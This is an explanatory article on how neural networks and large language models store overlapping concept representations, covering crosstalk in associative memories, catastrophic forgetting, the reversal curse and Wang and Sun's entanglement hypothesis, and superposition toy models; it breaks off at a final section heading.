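# Interference between concept representations in neural networks

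## How a network turns a name into a concept, and what overlap means

A neural network consists of layers of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, and training sets the weights so that the final output fits the data. In a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, the task is to predict the next piece of text. In learning to do this, the network stores facts about people, places and things in its weights, and many concepts come to use the same parts of the network. One concept can then distort the network's output for another, or learning about one can change what the network has stored about the other. Researchers call these unwanted effects interference. They disagree about how much damage it does, and some think most of the sharing is useful.

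### From tokens to a person

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) uses the example sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Suppose "Tom" and "Smith" are one token each. For each token, the network looks up a fixed list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The embedding of "Smith" is the same whether the text is about Tom Smith or Adam Smith.

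Most LLMs are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, then works on each token position separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, a list of numbers for that position. In Meta's Llama 2-7B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

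In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so no information about "Smith" can reach the position of "Tom", and the model has to combine the two halves of the name at "Smith". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "The Space Needle", where a model cannot add facts about Seattle at "Space" because the next word could be "Jam" or "Station". It also describes experiments in which Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) found that information about an entity gathers at the last token of its name.

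The network joins a word's tokens in its early layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that Llama 2-7B handles as one token and split them in two. They compared the hidden state at the second fragment with the one the model computes for the whole word. Some splits succeeded ("po" and "or" came out close to "poor") and some failed ("err" and "or" stayed far from "error"). Next they copied the output of a single component from a successful run into a failed one, and measured how far the hidden state moved towards the successful word. For pairs that differed in the first fragment, copying the attention output of one early layer closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that differed in the second fragment, copying the attention output closed 1%, and copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the first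 fragment to the last position, where the MLP combines it with what is already there. They found this two-stage structure in twelve models from eight families. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes a compatible pattern, in which attention to previous tokens is high in the first two or three layers and then drops by up to about 90%. These tests do not directly cover people's names, which are a harder case than split words.

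Wang and Sun call the lower layers, which turn a name into a concept, the recognition module. The layers above them form the semantic module, which combines concepts to predict other concepts. The concept representation of Tom Smith is the activation pattern at "Smith" at the end of the recognition module.

That pattern does not always contain the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether models could write out a full name from the last token's hidden state alone. The best models succeeded for up to 65% of the names, and for up to 93% when they could also copy from the surrounding text. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. Writing out a name is a stricter test than storing facts about the person, so a model may still have stored something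 about the people whose names it failed to write out.

### Directions, overlap and shared units

A hidden unit is one of the numbers computed inside a layer. A pattern over several units is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. The dot product compares two patterns by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. Dividing it by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

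Suppose a layer has four units and these patterns:

- Tom Smith: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- Tom Baker: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- Paris: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The patterns for the two Toms have a dot product of 1. Each pattern has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. The pattern for Paris has an overlap of 0 with both.

The simplest way to avoid all overlap is to give every entity its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. It is easy to understand, but a layer with four units can represent only four entities. The alternative is a distributed representation, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto define as a many-to-many relation in which each concept uses many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Four units that are either on or off can form sixteen patterns.

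Sharing units does not by itself produce overlap. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) use the same two units but have a dot product of 0. More generally, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of directions keeps any right angles between them but can leave every neuron responding to several features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a dog". Overlap becomes unavoidable only when a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition.

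### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer does two multiplications with a simple step between them. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is the incoming hidden state. The matrix W_in turns x into a list of hidden units, σ is a nonlinear function (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and W_out turns the result back into a vector the size of the hidden state. Following Meng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues treat W_out as a store in which the pattern of hidden units is the key and the output is the value. At "Smith", the key would be the pattern the name produced, and the value would be a vector that later layers can use to predict "Mary Stone".

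Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, divide the same arithmetic differently. They count each hidden unit as one entry, whose key is the unit's incoming weights, and the output is a weighted sum of all the entries' values. Either way, the layer returns a blend. Busigin and Pinter found that when they scaled the MLP's output up and down, the quality of the word changed smoothly, with no threshold, and they reject the idea of a discrete lookup at the stage where fragments become words. Their result counts against a store with a separate entry for each word, but it is compatible with a store that returns blended values.

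Such a store is much older than the transformer. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) and *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) describe nearly the same design, now known as a linear associative memory. It stores a key-value pair by multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value and adding the products to a grid of weights. Anderson modeled nerve cells, and made the change at each synapse proportional to the product of the activity on its two sides.

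For two pairs the grid is

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where each term is one such table of products. To read the memory, multiply W by a key. If the keys have length one, reading with k₁ gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₁·k₂)v₂

The first term is the answer, and the second is interference from the other pair, which Kohonen called crosstalk. The crosstalk is proportional to the overlap between the keys.

Let k₁ = (1, 0) be the key for Tom Smith and v₁ = (1, 0) the value for Mary Stone. Let k₂ be the key for Tom Baker and v₂ = (0, 1) the value for his wife, Ann Field.

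| Overlap k₁·k₂ | k₂ | Reading with k₁ | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Mary Stone alone |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0.5) | Mary Stone plus half of Ann Field |

A later layer that picks the strongest candidate still gets Mary Stone in both rows. Crosstalk causes errors when it accumulates. If three other stored people each had a key that overlapped Tom Smith's by 0.5, and all three had the value v₂, the reading would be v₁ + 1.5v₂ and the layer would pick the wrong answer. Crosstalk can also cancel, because overlaps can be negative. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) measures how closely the pattern of key overlaps aligns with the pattern of values that favour a particular wrong answer, on a scale from 0, where the crosstalk cancels, to 1.

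With many pairs of random keys and values, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the power of the noise relative to the signal is about N/d, where N is the number of pairs and d is the length of the keys. A thousand pairs with keys of length 4,000 would give a ratio of about a quarter. But keys in a trained model are not random, and the weights are not a plain sum of products. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) notes that researchers have observed associative memories in the weight matrices of transformers trained on factual recall. Training can also adjust those matrices to compensate for overlap between keys. In the second row of the table, the grid with rows (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15) returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and exactly v₂ for k₂. Such a grid exists whenever no key is a weighted sum of the others, which is impossible once there are more keys than dimensions.

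### Where overlap comes from, and when it does harm

Keys can overlap because names share tokens. Wang and Sun built artificial names from a first and a last token and defined multiplicity as the number of entities that share each token. At their usual setting of 10, every person shares a first name with nine others and a last name with nine others. This overlap is mostly accidental, since Tom Smith and Tom Baker may have nothing else in common.

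Patterns can also overlap because the things they represent share properties. A network may represent two surgeons with some of the same hidden units because much of what is true of one is true of the other. Applying a fact about one surgeon to the other can then be a reasonable guess. In practice, overlap from shared names mixes with overlap from shared properties, since a surname often carries information about family or country.

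Overlap can cause harm during reading, when the weights are fixed and a query for Tom Smith brings back part of Tom Baker's value. It can also cause harm during learning, when an update meant for Tom Smith changes weights that Tom Baker also uses. These need separate tests, as the corrected grid above shows. It has no crosstalk when read. But if Tom Smith remarries and the network stores the change by adding uk₁ᵀ to the grid, where u is the correction, reading with Tom Baker's key gives his old value plus 0.5u, even though nothing about him has changed. Wang and Sun call this mixing of updates entanglement and regard it as a problem only during learning. They think shared structure is harmless once learning is over, and often makes storage more efficient.

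### Width and sparsity

Two remedies recur in the literature, more width and more sparsity, and each word has two meanings.

Width can mean the number of dimensions in the hidden state (4,096 in Llama 2-7B) or the number of hidden units in an MLP layer. Widening the hidden state gives concept representations more room as they pass between layers. Widening the MLP lengthens the keys, as Hu and colleagues use the term, but doesn't change the size of the hidden state.

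Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Shi and colleagues express it as a small probability that a feature is nonzero on a given input. If two features almost never occur together, their directions can overlap with little error in reading either one, because the other is usually absent.

Activation sparsity measures how few of a network's units are active for one input. Kohonen observed that patterns with many zeros are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles). In a network of 1,000 on-off units, two concepts that each switch on a random 500 share about 250, and their cosine is about 0.5. If each switches on a random 10, they share an average of 0.1 units, and their cosine averages 0.01. However, fewer patterns are available when so few units are active. According to the University of Toronto slides, the most efficient code for on-off neurons keeps each one active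 half the time, though such a code may be less suited to associating responses with representations.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse has become the main test case for interference during learning. A language model learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, yet cannot complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Berglund, Tong and colleagues first reported this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and summarized it as a model trained on "A is B" failing on "B is A". That summary is imprecise, because merely exchanging A and B can produce a statement that does not follow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test asks for the inverse relation, so that "wife" becomes "husband".

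The failure persists in newer models, but it is milder than its name suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 LLMs on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in something like its original context. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models often store the link but have trouble producing the name.

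Those facts are a lenient test because a model's training data may state many of them in both directions. Controlled training removes that possibility. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on forward facts alone, and its success rate on the reversed questions was near zero. Changing the training data raised that rate to 50%. A model that improves at reversal may still store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs of this in models whose training objective had improved their reversal.

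## The view that overlap corrupts learning

Some researchers think that interference during learning not only damages single facts but also keeps networks from learning general rules, such as the rule that if Mary Stone is Tom Smith's wife, then he is her husband. Wang and Sun argue for this view in a paper presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They treat this failure to reverse a relation, known as the reversal curse, as a case of the binding problem, the long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience of how a system made of shared parts keeps together the pieces that belong to one thing. Their argument builds on a problem that psychologists found in much smaller networks in the late 1980s.

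### Catastrophic interference

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it knew them all, they began to teach it the 17 facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of training on the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Ratcliff found the same effect in networks of other sizes and types.

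People forget too, but more slowly. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The second list gradually weakened their memory of the first. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of this task on a network, it again lost the first list abruptly.

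Researchers already knew that shared weights cause some interference. *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988) lists interference among the severe limitations of linear associative memories, and notes that related items interfere most. But researchers were surprised by how severe it could be. McCloskey and Cohen noted that others sometimes described the problem as mild or easy to avoid.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed the forgetting directly on overlap between representations. He pointed out that a network can forget even when it is nowhere near full, whereas older work on crosstalk dealt with memories that were too full. He trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then added a twelfth. When he tested one of the original eleven, at least one output unit was almost always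 completely wrong, and the network needed an average of 330 more training cycles to relearn the association. A network that had seen a pair 1,000 times lost it as fast as one that had seen it 100 times.

The cause is how training changes weights. The standard method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Weights leaving an inactive hidden unit contributed nothing, so only those leaving active units change, and each change affects every other item that uses the same unit. A look-up table avoids this problem because each item has its own entry, but it can't apply what it has stored about one item to another. French concluded that some trade-off between forgetting and generalization is inevitable.

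The results of these experiments don't transfer directly to large language models, for three reasons. First, the networks learned one set of facts after the other. Networks of this type avoid the problem when training mixes old and new items, and language model training mixes millions of subjects. Second, earlier training can prevent the interference. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Third, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the stored information is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later studies found cases of deeper loss.

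Forgetting remains a problem when training isn't mixed. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) concludes that deep networks still have almost no ability to learn one thing after another. But the reversal curse also appears in models that learn all their facts together, so overlap can explain it only if overlap also harms learning in mixed training.

### How an update for one concept moves another

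Wang and Sun derive such an effect for a single layer. Let α be the pattern of activations that the name "Tom Smith" produces just below that layer, and β the pattern for "Tom Baker". The layer multiplies each pattern by the same matrix of weights, W, to produce the two concept representations:

a = Wα and b = Wβ

Training measures the network's error as a single number, the loss L. The gradient ∂L/∂a lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in a rose slightly, so moving a in the opposite direction reduces the loss. If the network kept a as a separate list of adjustable numbers, a training step would be

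Δa = −η ∂L/∂a

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The network has no such list. It computes a from α each time, and training can change a only by changing W.

Each weight in W carries one number of α to one number of a. Its gradient is the activation at its input times the gradient at its output. Since both people use W, their contributions add up:

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂a)αᵀ + (∂L/∂b)βᵀ

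Gradient descent changes W by −η times this sum. To see what happens to Tom Smith's representation, multiply the change in W by α. The product αᵀα is the squared length of α, written ‖α‖², and βᵀα is the same number as αᵀβ. The result is

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended step, rescaled. The second moves Tom Smith's representation in the direction that would reduce the loss for Tom Baker, by an amount proportional to the overlap between their activation patterns. Wang and Sun call this second term entanglement. It has the same form as the crosstalk in a linear associative memory, but it mixes corrections instead of stored values.

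Take α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), which share their middle unit. The overlap is 1, and ‖α‖² is 2. Let η be 0.1, and let the gradients be (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. Then

Δa = −0.1 × 2 × (1, 0) − 0.1 × 1 × (0, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1)

The second number in a did not need to change to reduce the loss, but it fell by 0.1 because of Tom Baker. By the same calculation, b moves by (−0.1, −0.2).

Adding and subtracting these two results shows how overlap affects learning over many steps. The sum a + b moves by −3η times the sum of the two gradients, and the difference a − b moves by −η times their difference. In this example, the layer therefore learns what the two men have in common three times as fast as what distinguishes them, which is an advantage only if they are alike. With no overlap, it would learn both at the same speed.

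With more than two people, the second term becomes a sum over everyone whose pattern overlaps Tom Smith's. Suppose each person's pattern has one active unit for the first name and one for the last name. Tom Smith's own gradient is multiplied by 2, and the gradient of each person who shares one of his names is multiplied by 1. If 18 people share one of his names, and their gradients are as long as his but point in unrelated directions, their combined contribution over a full pass through the data is about √18, or 4.2, times the length of one gradient, compared with 2 times for his own. With 38 people, it is about 6.2 times. If their gradients partly point the same way, the combined contribution is larger.

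### What the derivation leaves out

The formula is exact under Wang and Sun's assumptions of one layer, activations that stay fixed during the step, no residual connection and no bias. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and a bias is an adjustable number that the layer adds regardless of its input.

Two of the omissions, residual connections and biases, do little to weaken the argument. If α is fixed, adding it to the output through a residual connection doesn't affect how a changes when W changes. A bias makes the mixing worse because it acts like one more unit that is always on, which raises the overlap between every pair of patterns by 1. With a bias, Tom Smith's representation in the example would move by (−0.3, −0.2).

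The assumption of fixed activations matters more. In a real network the lower layers learn at the same time, so α and β change too. This can increase the mixing, since an update to the embedding of "Tom" affects every Tom. It can also reduce the mixing, if the lower layers learn to give the two names more distinct patterns. The formula for one step can't show which effect is larger over a whole training run. The formula also applies only to plain gradient descent. Widely used methods such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, so the change in a no longer splits into two simple terms.

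Overlap also doesn't make the right representations unreachable, because W can compensate for it. Training can reach a suitable W in small steps even if each step is partly wrong. If an update for Tom Baker worsens the model's recall of a fact about Tom Smith that is in the training data, the loss on that fact rises and later updates correct the error.

Training does not repair reversed facts in this way. If the training text says only that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, the loss never measures whether the network can name Mary Stone's husband. The network can do so only if updates for the original statement also leave the representations of both people in the right place for the reversed one. Updates from facts about other people can disturb this arrangement without affecting the training loss. This is the best reason to think that entanglement could harm generalization even when the network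 learns every fact in its training data. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### A test with invented names

Wang and Sun trained transformers on artificial facts, which let them control which entities shared a name and which direction of each fact appeared in training. They used 50,000 training entities, 30,000 test entities, and six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband". The training entities let a model learn which relations are inverses of each other. The test entities then show whether it can apply that rule to a fact it was trained on in only one direction.

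Each name had two tokens, and at the usual multiplicity of 10 each entity shared a token with 18 others. Unlike real surnames, these tokens carried no information about the facts, so sharing them brought no benefit.

The experiment had two main versions. In one, each entity had its own embedding, so there were no names to decode and no token-level overlap. In the other, the model received the two tokens and its recognition module had to turn them into a concept representation.

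Wang and Sun scored most of the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks the candidate answers, and each question scores one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer scores 1 in first place and 0.25 in fourth. A model can therefore average 0.25 by putting the right answer first a quarter of the time and near the bottom otherwise, or by usually putting it fourth.

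### Why the model predicts vectors

When the models read and produced names in the ordinary way, token by token, their accuracy on the reversed questions was 0.0%. Wang and Sun attribute this partly to inconsistency, their separate hypothesis that a model represents an entity differently when reading about it than when predicting it. Because accuracy couldn't fall below zero, they couldn't use this setup to test whether more overlap makes reversal worse. To study entanglement, they needed a form of training under which reversal at least sometimes works.

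The model is based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the internal representation of something instead of the thing itself. Given Tom Smith and the relation "wife", the semantic module outputs a vector, and training pulls that vector towards the one that the recognition module computes for "Mary Stone". The model starts from this same "Mary Stone" vector when a question begins with her name, so the two directions of the fact share a representation, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

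A network trained to predict vectors could make every prediction perfect by giving all entities the same vector, without learning anything. Wang and Sun prevent this with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing its prediction closer to the correct vector than to the vectors of other entities.

A common form of contrastive loss turns the similarity scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the negative logarithm of the correct vector's share. If the correct vector scores 3 and two others score 1 and 0, its share is about 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If all three vectors are identical, each has a share of one third and the loss rises to 1.10, so giving every input the same vector is a poor solution.

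Contrastive training also makes overlap matter more. To learn that the answer is Mary Stone, the model has to push its prediction away from other entities, some of whom are also called Mary or Stone. So one question can produce gradients for many representations at once, and if their activation patterns overlap, the updates mix.

### What happened as the models got deeper

| What the model receives | What it predicts | Layers | Reversed questions |
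|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per entity | The entity | All depths tested | MRR 0.944 to 0.951 |
| Two-token names | Names, token by token | – | 0.0% accuracy |
| Two-token names | Concept vectors (JEPA) | 1 recognition, 1 semantic | MRR 0.864 |
| Two-token names | Concept vectors (JEPA) | 3 recognition, 18 semantic | MRR 0.230 |

When every entity had its own embedding, the models reversed facts well at all depths, so they could learn that two relations are inverses and apply this to new entities. When entities were represented by names instead, the shallowest JEPA model scored a little lower, at 0.864, and the deepest fell to 0.230. Wang and Sun ran the JEPA experiment with three random seeds, so a single bad starting point probably didn't cause so large a drop.

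Even the deepest model did better than random guessing among 1,000 candidates, which would give an MRR of less than 0.01. But when Wang and Sun raised the multiplicity to 20, so that each entity shared a token with 38 others, the deeper models scored close to zero.

They take these results as support for entanglement, because reversal works when entities have separate embeddings and gets worse as names overlap more. They also found that a memory layer, which keeps concepts more separate, improved generalization further.

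### Is overlap the cause?

The result with separate embeddings shows that deep transformers can learn this kind of rule, which rules out the simplest objection. But the training objective differed as well as the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. In the JEPA models, the recognition module produces the vectors that the semantic module must predict, so the targets move during training. Deeper models may learn less well from moving targets whether or not names overlap. Training models with separate embeddings on the same contrastive loss, at the same depths, would help distinguish these explanations.

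It is also unclear why depth should increase entanglement. The formula describes one layer and contains no term for depth. More layers provide more places for updates to mix, which would fit the results, but more recognition layers also give the network more chances to separate similar names. The shallowest and deepest models in the table differ in both modules, and 17 of the 19 extra layers are in the semantic module, which comes after the network has decoded the name. Comparing only these two models can't show which extra layers caused the damage.

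The multiplicity result is stronger evidence, because varying multiplicity changes how many names share tokens without changing the depth. But it controls overlap only at the input. Suppose a network represented each person by adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. The difference between Tom Smith and Tom Baker would then equal the difference between Ann Smith and Ann Baker, and the network couldn't store unrelated facts about the four people. To store such facts, it needs hidden units that respond to particular combinations of names. The patterns for two people who share a token can therefore be very different at the layer that Wang and Sun's formula describes.

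Higher multiplicity might also cause errors when the answer is read out. If Tom Smith's final vector lies close to those of the other Toms and Smiths, a slightly inaccurate prediction can rank several of them above him, even if the network learned the reversal rule without any entanglement. This could account for much of the drop at multiplicity 10. A model that always ranked Tom Smith and the 18 people who share one of his names above everyone else, but in random order, would have an MRR of about 0.19, compared with 0.230 for the deepest model.

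Confusion of this kind can't explain the deeper models' near-zero scores at multiplicity 20. A model that narrowed the answer down to the right person and the 38 others, then ranked them at random, would still score about 0.11. Entanglement could explain the low scores, but so could a general failure of contrastive training when too many names are alike.

The most direct evidence would be a measurement of αᵀβ, the overlap in the formula, but Wang and Sun appear not to have made one. They infer entanglement from its expected effect on reversal, so their experiments don't show whether deeper models have more overlap or whether the entities with the most overlap fail most often. In their abstract, they fairly describe entanglement as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

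French did measure overlap in his much smaller networks. For each hidden unit, he took the smaller of its activations for two patterns, and averaged these values over all the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3 on this measure. He then changed the training procedure to alter the overlap, and found that networks with less of it generally relearned old associations faster. His networks had eight hidden units and he tested forgetting rather than reversal, so the result doesn't show whether overlap impairs reversal in transformers. But one could apply the same measure to Wang and Sun's models by recording the activations at each layer and checking whether overlap rises as reversal gets worse.

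In Wang and Sun's data, every entity shares its tokens with the same number of others. Another test would be to train a single model on some entities with unique names and others that share their names with dozens, which would keep depth and training objective the same for all of them. Entanglement predicts that the model would do worst on reversed questions about the entities with the most shared names, and that many of its wrong answers would be people with entirely different names. If the wrong answers were mostly people who share a first or last name with the correct entity, confusion during reading would be the better explanation.

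## The view that overlap is the price of too few dimensions

A second view attributes overlap to limited storage rather than to learning. Text mentions far more people, places and properties than any layer has dimensions, so a network has to leave many of them out or let their directions overlap. But any one sentence involves only a few of them. On this view, a network therefore does best to store its features, including entities such as Tom Smith, in nearly perpendicular directions, even though this adds a little noise when it reads one back.

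Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave this view its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They suggest that superposition makes a trained network roughly a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

Geometry makes this view plausible. The hidden state of Llama 2-7B has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues review a formula for the least possible overlap, which gives a typical cosine of about 1/64 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. If all the other features were active at full strength with random signs, their combined noise would be about 16 times as large as the signal from the feature being read. If only 50 others were active, the noise would be about 0.11 times as large as that signal.

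### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a hidden vector of only m numbers, h = Wx. The network then uses the same matrix, turned on its side, to reconstruct the input:

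x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of adjustable biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network always keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often features occur. For five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements:

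| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of inputs | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of inputs | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

Larger versions, such as 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions before the more important ones did.

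### How the network filters the noise

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. Its diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature affects its own output. The off-diagonal entries are the interference, because they determine how strongly one feature affects the output for another.

In a regular pentagon with arrows of length one, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features farther away. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

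(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, which is the correct output for absent features. The two values of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but it would also reduce the correct output from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows can compensate for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes back as exactly 1 and the others as 0, but a feature with a value of 0.5 comes back as only 0.28. A bias this large therefore distorts weak signals, and the trained pentagons use only a slight negative bias.

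Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum of two costs. In a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and the second is the loss from interference. Because the overlap is squared, negative interference adds as much to the loss as positive interference. With the ReLU, when a single feature is present at a value of 1, each interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the overlap plus the bias is negative, which explains why the trained networks so often use opposite directions.

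The filter can fail when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon both have a value of 1 and there is no bias, the network reconstructs each as 0.19 and the absent feature 2, which lies between them, as 0.62. If each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, about 59% of inputs contain no feature, 33% contain one and 8% contain two or more. The network can therefore store three more features with errors on only a small share of inputs.

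### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of interference in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network must not mistake it for the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must recognize both without overestimating either.

Take two on-off features, A and B, whose directions have an overlap of 0.5. Reading the hidden vector along A's direction gives four possible results:

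| Present | Reading along A | After subtracting 0.5, applying a ReLU and doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 2 |

The filter removes the alternating interference completely, but when both features are present it returns A at twice its real strength. To correct this, the network would have to treat 1 and 1.5 as the same but 0.5 as different, which a single ReLU can't do.

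Simultaneous interference is also much rarer. If each of two features is present with probability p, independently of the other, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2p when p is small. Both are present with probability p². When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability that exactly one is present falls from 0.18 to about 0.02, and the probability that both are present falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

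The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p, since the feature is useful only when it occurs. As features become rarer, the ratio of harm to benefit therefore stays roughly constant for alternating interference but shrinks towards zero for simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether features share dimensions.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-off features in one dimension. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1. One ReLU reads the positive part of the hidden number and another reads the negative part. Both readings are correct unless the features occur together, in which case they cancel and both seem absent. If each feature is independently on with probability p, the expected squared error is p² per feature, or 2p² in total. Storing only the first feature and always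 outputting zero for the second gives an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison would let the network output the average value of the feature it doesn't store. That lowers the error to p(1 − p), and sharing with the same two ReLUs is then better only when p is below 1/3.

In the same example, a linear readout explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who looks for a feature with a linear test could therefore get a poor score even though the network can read the feature almost perfectly.

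### Names as features that exclude each other

Two features that can never occur together cause no simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues point out that short sequences of tokens have this property. At any one position, a text can have just completed "social security" or "prime factors", but not both. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. In one early layer, three neurons responded to "social security", and none was reliable alone. The sum of their activations distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because the three neurons had few other phrases in common.

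The early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as one would expect if they filter interference the way the toy model does.

Names of people work similarly. At the position of "Smith", the name might be Tom Smith or Adam Smith, but it can't be both. Gurnee and colleagues think GPT-3 can probably recognize the names of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), so its neurons would have to respond to combinations of name tokens and represent people jointly. On this account, the patterns for Tom Smith and Tom Baker can overlap with little harm if the network can filter out the weaker match.

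This argument applies best to the position where a name ends. Later in a sentence about both men, attention can bring information about each of them into the same hidden state, where the two can interfere again. The argument also applies less well to a person's properties. If Tom Smith is a Canadian surgeon, the network may need to read "Canadian" and "surgeon" at once. Toy models tend to make co-occurring features orthogonal when there are enough dimensions, but *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align related features systematically enough that near-orthogonality is the wrong ideal.

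The Pythia results are also weaker evidence for a shortage of dimensions than they may seem. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there are more features than neurons, but they did not count the features. A neuron can respond to unrelated things even in a layer that has more dimensions than it needs. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights assigned several features to the same neuron, and the features stayed there through training. The results on compounds show that neurons jointly recognize phrases, but they do not establish that this was necessary.

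### Why cheap reading can still mean costly learning

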